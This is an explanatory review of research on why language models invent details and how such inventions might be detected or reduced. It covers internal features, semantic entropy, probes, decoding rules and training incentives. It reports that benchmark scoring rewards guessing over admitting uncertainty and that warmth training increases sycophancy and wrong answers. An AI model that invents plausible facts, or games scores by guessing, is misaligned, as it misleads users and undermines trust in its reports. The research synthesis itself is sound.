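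When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed a sentence about him with "pickleball". The researchers found "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

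| Request | Usual response | Change to the features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Known answer" weakened | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Unknown name" strengthened | Still no refusal |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher | A famous paper he did not write | "Known answer" weakened | Eventually declines |

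The Karpathy example shows how the mechanism can fail. His name weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model then named the wrong paper. If Lind's name is familiar from her career, it could switch off the default refusal in the same way, even though the model never learned why she left Halden. This would explain some invented details about well-known people without relying on narrative coherence.

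The evidence has limits. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar signals a few months earlier in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some internal signals were active almost only for known items, and others almost only for unknown ones.

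When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" signal in the smallest Gemma 2 model, the model refused to answer nearly every question about unfamiliar items. Removing the signal sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening a "known" signal reduced them only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. The larger models showed weaker effects. The "unknown" signal also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts, so it seems to affect recall as well as refusal.

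Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of error just before the model began to answer, using only questions it did not decline. In a small Gemma model, one signal tended to be stronger before wrong answers. Its AUC was 0.73, meaning that the signal was stronger for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time (chance would give 50%). In ordinary text, the same signal responded to sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation."

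So a model can contain a sign that information is missing and still give a wrong answer. But the sign is unreliable, and the questions were about single facts. When a model writes a life story, the sign might be weaker or less likely to affect the text.

### Semantic entropy

Researchers can also look for uncertainty from outside, by asking the same question several times. The method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "After a row with her bosses" and "following a quarrel with the management" would count as one reason. If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is

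H = −Σ p log p

If a model answers "Why did Lind leave Halden?" ten times, and eight answers mention a quarrel while two mention an illness, the semantic entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, mostly short factual questions, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. A version that measured only variation in wording reached 0.69.

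Long texts need extra steps. If a model simply rewrites the next sentence of a biography, one version may turn to the person's family and another to their profession, which shows uncertainty about the order of topics rather than the facts. The researchers therefore took GPT-4's biographies of 21 people with little coverage online and processed them claim by claim:

1. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims.
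2. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer.
3. GPT-4 answered each question three more times.
4. The program calculated the entropy of those three answers plus the original claim, and averaged it over the questions.

This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

But semantic entropy measures whether a model is consistent. If all ten answers mention a quarrel, the entropy is 0 whether or not there was one. Coherence pressure could make this problem worse. Once a biography has mentioned Lind's rival firm, every new sample that takes the earlier text into account may give the same obvious reason, a quarrel. Invented objects in image descriptions recurred in a similar way. The inventions that fit the story best may therefore be the hardest to find with this method.

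### Detecting invented details as they appear

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had models write long answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and labelled it supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations.

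For each token, the probe computes the probability that it belongs to an invented detail:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at that token. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The whole detail gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A more powerful version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model itself.

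The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of invented details that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

| Method | AUC, trivia | AUC, long factual answers | Invented details caught in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 72% |

The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy, because Obeso and colleagues had the model continue from the text just before each detail without first turning the claims into questions. The labels were also imperfect. In a test, Claude caught 81% of planted errors but also flagged 16% of unaltered details.

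Asking the model directly worked much less well. When the researchers quoted a sentence from a long answer and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, the AUC was only 0.58–0.68, and extra training for this task barely helped. A model's activity can therefore contain more information about its errors than its answers to questions about them.

Signs that a model is inventing are not easy to see in its internal activity without labelled examples. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) grouped internal activity by similarity alone and found no obvious separation between hallucinated and sound responses. The study was small and relied on GPT-4.1 for its labels.

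Even the best probe is not yet reliable enough for everyday use. Suppose a text contains 100 details, ten of them invented. At the setting in the table, the LoRA probe would flag about seven of the invented details and wrongly flag nine of the others. In another test, the program stopped Llama from answering short questions whenever the probe's score rose too high. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, but right answers also fell, from 212 to 96.

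### A reader can detect inventions too

Most of the signal that probes pick up seems to come from the model reading the text rather than having written it, so a probe's success doesn't show that a model registers its own inventions. Obeso and colleagues fed each model's text to other models and applied the probes trained on those models. The AUC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than with the probe trained on the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model had written the text.

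In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had "observer" models read a source, a question and an answer that another model had written. A probe on the observer's activity then estimated whether the answer contained anything the source didn't support. On 2,700 answers by six models, the probes on four observers reached AUCs of 0.88–0.89. When the researchers instead asked the observers for a verdict, the AUCs were between 0.42 and 0.73.

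The observers could compare the answer with the source in front of them, but a model that writes about Lind from memory has nothing to compare the quarrel with. Still, both studies found that internal activity is more informative than a direct yes or no, even in a model that did not write the text.

To show that the writer has private information, researchers would have to find inventions that the writer's probe detects but equally capable readers miss. Timing also matters, because the probes of Obeso and colleagues read the activity at a token already in the text and could be detecting a doubt that arose only after the model wrote the detail. The signal Ferrando and colleagues found before wrong answers is better evidence of doubt at the time of writing, even though its AUC is lower.

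Observers' results also depend on how common errors are. F1 combines the share of flags that were right with the share of bad answers caught. It fell to 0.40 for the two writing models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, while the best observer's F1 over all six models was 0.76. Summaries were the hardest task for every observer. Combining the best observer's probe with a detector that marks individual words raised the overall AUC to 0.92.

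### Errors that rewording cures

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) tested whether models that answered wrongly had the relevant knowledge available at all. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions, then repeated them with different wordings, instructions and decoding settings. The table lists the paper's semantic illusions as "curable" errors and its confabulations, which stay wrong and confident in every version, as "persistent" ones. The table shows what happened to the labels when one of the instructions added, "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

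| Type of wrong answer | Without the added instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Curable | 62% | 64% |
| Persistent | 36% | 4% |
| Model expressed uncertainty at least once | 2% | 32% |

Most persistent errors therefore disappeared once the model was allowed to admit uncertainty. Similarly, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing a public mood when Usman's forms included the option "insufficient evidence". Both results suggest that the models often had some signal that they didn't know, and that the instructions helped determine whether their answers reflected it.

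The result is weaker than it looks, because a single "I don't know" among all the versions of a question is enough to change its label. The labels also cover only questions the model first got wrong, so they can't show whether the instruction made it decline questions it could answer. Rewording also helped less often than the label "curable" suggests, since for half of the curable questions, no more than about one rewording in six gave the right answer.

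The few persistent errors were hard to detect. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of the curable errors. Methods that read internal activity did better on persistent errors than those that relied on the model's words or on agreement between answers. That is encouraging for detecting invented reasons, since a model that never learned why Lind left can't find out by rereading the question. But the study's questions had short, known answers.

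### Coherence is not the same as support

A model's activity also contains information about whether a text is coherent. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch stories, each ending with a sentence that contains "again" or "too". In one story, Megan eats an apple "again", which is incoherent in versions where she has earlier eaten a pear but not an apple. The models generally gave the repeated word, here "apple", a lower probability in incoherent versions than in coherent ones. Among the incoherent versions, though, they gave it a higher probability if the story had already mentioned it, for example as an apple that Megan did not eat. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call a coherence illusion.

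The researchers trained a probe on one small model to tell which of four versions of a story the model had read. The probe was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's activity was similar for the misleading version and the fully coherent one. When the researchers switched off 25 of the units in the model's attention mechanism, the probability of the repeated word changed in the three versions that had mentioned it earlier, but not in the fourth.

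The probe figure is probably a little high, because it comes from only 36 sets of stories and is the best result from many rounds of training. Still, the model seems to encode coherence in a form that a matching word can distort. For Lind's biography, such a signal might be worse than useless. A quarrel fits the story of a woman who founded a rival firm, so the coherence signal could favour it even if a signal of missing knowledge counted against it. Takmaz and colleagues measured only coherence, in stories the models read, so their experiment can't show which signal would have more influence when a model writes.

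### Would a detector notice an invented reason?

The name, firm, date and rejection are all correct in the sentence "Lind left Halden in 1991 because the management had rejected her engine design", but the rejection was not why she left. A detector that looks for invented names, dates and numbers would miss this error.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They instructed Claude to mark the shortest possible span for each detail, and they used the tokens outside those spans as examples of what the probe should not flag. Early in training, a false "because" between two correct details would therefore, if anything, have trained the probe not to flag it.

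Half of the passages Claude marked were no more than five tokens long, but some were longer. One was a claim that the US Senate had never ratified something "due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", which gives a cause involving a real person, so the training data did include some causes. The researchers compared the probe's performance on people, dates, organisations and other standard categories and found little difference, but none of those categories covers reasons or motives.

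The probes may detect more than wrong names. They also predicted wrong answers to mathematics problems, with AUCs of 0.86–0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, despite having no training on mathematics. The signal that responded to a fire of unknown cause suggests that a model can represent the absence of an explanation. But mathematics problems have definite answers, and reading that a cause is unknown differs from failing to recall one.

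None of these studies scored connecting claims separately. A suitable test would use people whose reasons the model has learned for some decisions but not others. Researchers could train a probe on the model's activity just after "left Halden in 1991", before any reason appears, and check whether it distinguishes the two kinds of decision. They could then compare the probe's results on a life story with those on a list of dates.

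If the sign that a reason was missing were equally strong in both formats, but the model invented a reason only in the story, the story would be overriding that sign. If the sign were weaker in the story, the earlier text might be making the gap harder to detect. If neither format showed a sign, the model would be filling a gap it had not registered.

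## Does the way words are sampled change how much is invented?

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and a decoding rule uses them to choose one. A rule that chooses partly at random will sometimes pick an unlikely word, and some false details get into a text that way. But if the most likely continuation is an invention, such as a quarrel to explain why Marta Lind left Halden, a rule that favors likely words more strongly makes the invention more likely to appear.

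### Greedy decoding, temperature and nucleus sampling

Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest token. Other rules draw a token at random, and temperature (T) controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest ones. The program divides the model's raw score z for each token by T before converting the scores to probabilities, a step that *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) writes as

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

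Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one favours the likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. "Temperature 0" is the usual name for greedy decoding. Typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*.

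Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

Suppose a model has learned that Lind left in 1991 but not why. Suppose also that, given the opening of her life story, a quarrel is the most likely continuation. The table uses made-up probabilities and treats each phrase as a single token.

| Text so far | What comes next | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
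|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lind left Halden in" | "1991" (true) | 95% | 99.7% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| "Lind left Halden in" | "1992" (false) | 5% | 0.3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| "Lind left Halden in 1991" | "after a quarrel" | 60% | 74% | 49% | 63% | 100% |
| "Lind left Halden in 1991" | The sentence ends | 35% | 25% | 37% | 37% | 0% |
| "Lind left Halden in 1991" | "for reasons that are not recorded" | 5% | 0.5% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

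At a temperature of 1, the model writes the wrong year 5% of the time. At a temperature of 2, this rises to √0.05 / (√0.05 + √0.95), or 19%. With nucleus sampling or greedy decoding, the model never writes the wrong year.

Unlike the wrong year, the invented quarrel becomes less likely as temperature rises. Its probability falls to 49% at the highest temperature and rises to 100% under greedy decoding, which removes randomness but still follows the model's tendency to favor a plausible continuation. Nucleus sampling also cuts off the honest admission, because it is as unlikely as the wrong year. Greedy decoding is not worse in general, since it would never have produced the quarrel if ending the sentence had been the most likely option.

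### Factual-nucleus sampling

An early attempt to get the accuracy of greedy decoding without its drawbacks came from Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. They supposed that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its start. Almost any opening can lead to a true sentence, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" only a few words will do. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the threshold p as the sentence goes on. For the token at position t in the sentence, the threshold is

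p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

The factor λ sets how fast the threshold shrinks, and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.7, the first five tokens of a sentence get these thresholds:

| Token | p × λ^(t−1) | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.700 |

After a full stop, the threshold goes back to 0.9.

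Lee and colleagues had models continue an opening sentence, then counted the names in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The results below are for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, given true opening sentences.

| Decoding rule | Names not in the article | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |
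| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |

With the higher floor, the method achieved about half of greedy decoding's advantage in accuracy with hardly any of its repetition. Lowering the floor improved accuracy further but also increased repetition. Greedy decoding's score may slightly overstate its accuracy, since a text that keeps repeating one sentence introduces few new names that could be wrong.

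These were pretrained models, far less accurate than today's assistants. The measure also counts only names, so it would miss an invented quarrel. A reason tends to come late in its sentence, where the method is strictest. If each word of "Lind left Halden in 1991" is one token, the next token is the sixth, and with a floor of 0.3 its threshold is 0.53. The quarrel has a probability of 0.60, which is already above that threshold, so it would be the only option left.

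### How much does chance matter in current models?

At ordinary settings, sampling often chooses among only a few tokens. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, recorded how many tokens each sampling rule kept while ten models wrote long texts. At a temperature of 1, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 kept a median of two tokens. At a temperature of 2, it kept about 90,000, because most programs apply the temperature first, and the nucleus must then include many unlikely tokens to reach 90% of the probability.

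Text sampled very loosely is usually nonsense rather than plausible fiction. La Rosa compared thirteen models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 on multiple-choice questions that require reasoning. Six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy at the higher temperature. In those six, more responses ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, but the share that were complete and wrong did not rise.

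When a model is uncertain, sampling at a high temperature can still make it produce a false detail. Roush and colleagues hid 16 coded values in novels and asked models to find them. With a million tokens of text and a temperature of 1.5, models found 59% of the values using nucleus sampling and 75% using a rule that always kept a small set of candidate words. At a temperature of 1, the two methods worked about equally well.

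Between temperatures of 0 and 1, most measured effects on accuracy are small. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent models on 1,094 knowledge questions at both settings, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models stayed about as faithful to a supplied text at every setting, though the older Falcon-7B's score on one dataset dropped from 0.60 to 0.47. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents, found 45 problems at the higher temperature and 62 at the lower, but the number varied so much between documents that the difference could be chance.

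### The study of 172 billion tokens

The largest test of temperature is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026). It covers 35 models with downloadable weights, which processed about 172 billion tokens of documents, questions and answers. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs at each setting.

The documents came from a method Roig introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2025). A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents a property from whom, and then uses templates to write documents from those facts. Every question therefore has a known answer. Some questions are about people or details that are not in the documents, and the fabrication rate is the share of those questions that a model answers anyway.

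Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Fabrication was lowest at temperature 0 in 42 of them and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 48. Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models, but the count does not show that raising the temperature generally helps. If temperature made no difference and each setting were equally likely to come out best, temperature 0 would be best in only about 22 of the 90 combinations, and it was best in almost twice that many.

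Raising the temperature above 0 seems to reduce fabrication in some models. With the shortest documents, DeepSeek V3 fabricated nearly 29% of the time at temperature 0 and 26.5% at its best setting. Its successor, DeepSeek V3.1, fabricated more at the higher temperature with documents of 128,000 tokens, 9.8% of the time at temperature 1 compared with 7.7% at temperature 0. Both changes are small next to the differences between models, whose best rates on the shortest documents ranged from 1.2% to 78%.

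The made-up table suggests one way a higher temperature could reduce invention. If a model assigns a slightly higher probability to a fabricated answer than to "the documents do not say", greedy decoding gives the fabricated answer every time, while random sampling sometimes gives the other. Roig did not test this explanation.

Temperature had a clearer effect on endless repetition. With the 128,000-token documents, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck in a loop in 14% of its answers at temperature 0 and in 2% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always picks the most likely next token, so it keeps repeating a phrase once that phrase has become the most likely continuation.

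Most of Roig's questions call for a short answer, so the results may not carry over to a biography. A longer text has more chances to include a false detail picked by accident. If every token had a 0.1% chance of being such a detail, a ten-token answer would contain at least one about 1% of the time, and a 1,000-token biography about 63% of the time. An accident early in a biography can also change what the model writes next, but a short answer ends before that matters.

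The model also faces a different choice. When asked about a tenant who doesn't exist, it has an obvious honest reply, and declining to answer doesn't hurt the style. In a life story, the model can avoid inventing a reason only by leaving the reason out or interrupting the story to admit that it doesn't know. Roig warns that temperature may affect summaries and creative writing differently.

### Contrastive decoding

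Contrastive decoding changes the probabilities themselves. It compares the model's prediction with a second one that is weaker or flawed in some way, and favours the tokens that gained most between the two. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a survey of 116 works that appeared in November, gives the general form:

score(w) = a × log p₊(w) − b × log p₋(w)

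Here p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is the flawed one, and a and b are weights. Most methods also rule out tokens to which p₊ assigns a very low probability, since otherwise a tiny p₋ could give a nonsensical token the highest score.

In DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), both predictions come from the same model. The model computes its prediction through a series of layers, and DoLa compares the last layer with an earlier one. Suppose the earlier layer gives "1992" a probability of 0.45 and "1991" a probability of 0.10, while the last layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Greedy decoding would write "1992". With both weights at 1, "1992" scores log(0.45 / 0.45) = 0 and "1991" scores log(0.40 / 0.10) = 1.39, so DoLa writes "1991".

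A token can gain probability across the layers because the model has retrieved a fact or, as Huang points out, because it is becoming more confident in a mistake. If "quarrel" became more likely as the layers processed the earlier mention of the rival firm, DoLa would favour it for the same reason it favoured the right year.

DoLa's best-known result comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of a LLaMA model's answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. This gain came mostly from the model giving informative answers more often. Huang's survey reports that informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while true ones fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

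*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that DoLa had almost no effect on long text, changing factual precision by between −0.5 and +0.4 percentage points across six models on LongFact prompts. On FActScore biographies, *DHI* (2026) reports that DoLa lowered the score of a chat model with 7 billion parameters from 63.8 to 61.3. *DHI*'s own method, which contrasts the model with a copy trained to hallucinate, raised the score from 63.8 to 68.1 and the number of facts per biography from 45.7 to 49.9, but it requires training a second model and running both for every token. The plain chat model answered only 37.5% of the requests and the *DHI* version 41.2%, so the scores leave out most of the people in the test.

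Researchers are still refining these methods. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model's attention to choose which early layer DoLa compares. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter test for models that take images, in which a contrast should lower the scores of invented objects without changing those of real ones. HalTrapper suppresses suspect objects in image descriptions with the same aim.

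Contrastive decoding with abstention, one of the newer methods in Huang's survey, mixes in a prediction from a prompt that tells the model to abstain. This could make the model more likely to write "for reasons that are not recorded" instead of inventing a reason. However, the weight given to abstaining depends on the model's confidence, so the model could still invent details when it is confident.

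### Keeping what several drafts agree on

Another approach is to sample several drafts and keep what most of them contain. This works well against occasional errors. In the made-up table at a temperature of 1, each draft has a 5% chance of giving the wrong year. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least three out of five give it is about 0.1%. The quarrel, however, has a 60% chance of appearing in each draft and a 68% chance of appearing in at least three, so a majority vote makes the model's most likely invention slightly more common. Semantic entropy has the same weakness because it also treats agreement as a sign of truth.

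Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, merge drafts in this way:

1. The model writes five drafts at a temperature of 0.9.
2. A program lines them up with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences, and marks the wording that all five share.
3. Between those shared passages, a second model groups the variants that mean the same thing.
4. The program keeps any passage that appears in a large enough share of the drafts.
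5. The second model repairs the grammar, or declines to answer if the remaining pieces are too fragmentary.

They compared this method with an older one, which has a model split every draft into claims, on biographies of 25 people. Factual precision was similar, at 0.62 for the new method and 0.59 for the older one, and the new method used 82% fewer tokens from the second model. Its biographies had on average 12 fewer false facts, but also 8 fewer true ones.

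The method also works when the drafts are very random. At a temperature of 2 it declined to write a biography more often, but the biographies it did produce were no less accurate, as one would expect if it mainly filters out accidental errors. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not guarantee truth. They also cite evidence that training models as assistants makes their drafts more alike, so some agreement may come from that training rather than from knowledge. The grammar repair could also introduce a connecting word, though they rarely saw it add a false statement.

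Cheng and colleagues' integrative decoding puts each whole draft into its own prompt, asks the question again in all the prompts at once, and picks the token with the highest total log-probability across them. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on LongFact, where recall counts supported claims up to 128. The times come from a separate test on short answers, with four drafts.

| Method | Precision | Recall at 128 | Time per token, compared with greedy |
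|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.0% | 70.7% | 1 |
| Choosing the most consistent draft by prompt | 89.7% | 71.8% | 9 |
| Rewriting from the segments that drafts share | 92.5% | 47.3% | 19 |
| Choosing the draft whose facts the others support | 92.5% | 68.0% | 82 |
| Integrative decoding | 92.2% | 77.7% | 11 |

Rewriting from shared segments raised precision by 2.5 points but cut recall by a third. Integrative decoding improved both in all six models Cheng and colleagues tested, although precision rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. It used 16 drafts on LongFact, so it would have needed more computation there than the table indicates. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gains may differ for current ones.

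### What this can show about coherence pressure

Zhao and colleagues generated GPT-4o's biographies with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, so random draws can't explain the unsupported claims they found. Missing knowledge, a trained habit of guessing and coherence pressure remain possible explanations, because each would affect which token is likeliest.

Nobody has measured whether invented reasons become more or less common as the temperature changes. Lee and colleagues counted names, Roig mostly asked for specific entries in the trap questions, and the LongFact and FActScore results don't include separate scores for reasons.

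With an open model, researchers could measure the probability that a reason follows "Lind left Halden in 1991" in a life story and in a list of the same facts, without sampling any text. A higher probability in the life story would be an effect of the format, since neither chance nor a difference in knowledge could explain it. To find out whether the model had learned that format from biographies or from later training as an assistant, they would need to repeat the comparison on the same model before and after that training.

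## Does training for fluent answers cost honesty?

After pretraining, developers turn a language model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on example answers and rewarding it for good answers of its own. Preference training pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate more highly. If raters like answers that read well and rarely check the facts, this could teach the model to write well but less truthfully.

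"Fluent" can mean well formed, confident in tone, or full of detail. "Lind left Halden in 1991 for reasons that are not recorded" is as well formed as "Lind left Halden in 1991 after a quarrel", but less detailed. "Lind may have left after a quarrel" keeps the quarrel but is less confident.

Training for well-formed prose probably harms honesty less than training for confidence or detail, because models already learn to write it in pretraining. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for mistakes in 900 texts, most of them by language models. Fewer than 1% had grammar or spelling errors, so raters had little reason to prefer one text to another for its grammar or spelling, whereas confidence and detail vary much more.

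### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on tests, most of which give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. Developers who aim for high scores will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

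Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined worked this way. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The researchers propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. The expected score of a guess is then

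p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score of a guess is above zero only if p is greater than t, while abstaining always scores 0. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The table shows the expected score of a guess.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
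|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If a model is 60% sure that Lind left after a quarrel, it should give that answer under the two milder rules and abstain under the two stricter ones. The instructions therefore have to state the threshold. If the penalty were hidden, models could not adapt to it, and whether a cautious or a bold model scored higher would depend on the rule.

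The argument is sound about what maximises a score. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from such scoring, because the researchers did not train models under both rules and compare them. They reprint a chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, which shows that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward, and matched it less well afterwards. But that training changed many things at once, so the chart doesn't isolate the effect of scoring.

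Rewarding guesses also encourages a model to invent details that play no part in a story, such as a birthday. The reward for guessing and the pull toward a coherent story coincide when a grader's checklist includes "explains why she left Halden". The model might earn the point by inventing a reason, but it can't earn it by leaving the reason out. It would have the same incentive to invent her birthday if the checklist included that instead.

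### Raters, confidence and length

Hosking and colleagues studied what influences a single overall rating of a text's quality. One group of crowdworkers marked ten types of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating.

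Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most, while factual errors and departures from the source had much smaller effects. Refusals are easy to spot, but facts take effort to check, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another more about refusals (0.94 on a scale up to 1) than about factual errors (0.64). Training on such ratings would therefore penalize a refusal more than a falsehood. However, the experiment doesn't show how raters would treat an answer that gives Lind's whole career but admits one gap, since that isn't a refusal.

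In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the texts, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

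Because the instructions changed the tone, this is good evidence that a confident tone makes raters overlook errors, although the researchers concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased. The evidence that raters reward confidence is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68, but good texts may sound more assertive.

Whether preference training makes models more assertive is even less certain. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a lot of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts were rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differed in many other ways.

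Some graders give higher scores to long answers, including the HealthBench checklists, whose scores OpenAI corrects for length. On HealthBench Professional, the version for clinicians, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 3,818 characters, and the correction lowered their score from 57.2 to 51.8.

A training reward that also favored longer answers would push a model to add detail, and in GPT-4o's biographies the added text was less accurate than the opening. But HealthBench is a test, not a training reward, and the extra sentences in a medical answer may well be true. To show that rewarding length causes models to invent details, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a length correction and check the claims in both versions' answers.

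### The cost of a warm tone

The clearest experiment on tone tested warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) produced warmer versions of chatbot answers from real conversations, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on these answers, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original on questions with checkable answers.

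Training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

Several checks make it likely that warmth was responsible:

- Three of the models also went through the same training with cold answers, which were concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates changed by anything from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
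- The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877. After an adjustment for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.
- Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge.

The second check rules out extra detail as the explanation. The third suggests that the models still had most of their knowledge but used it less reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold and warm answers may have differed in more than warmth, but this comparison is still much better controlled than the one between Llama 2 and competing models.

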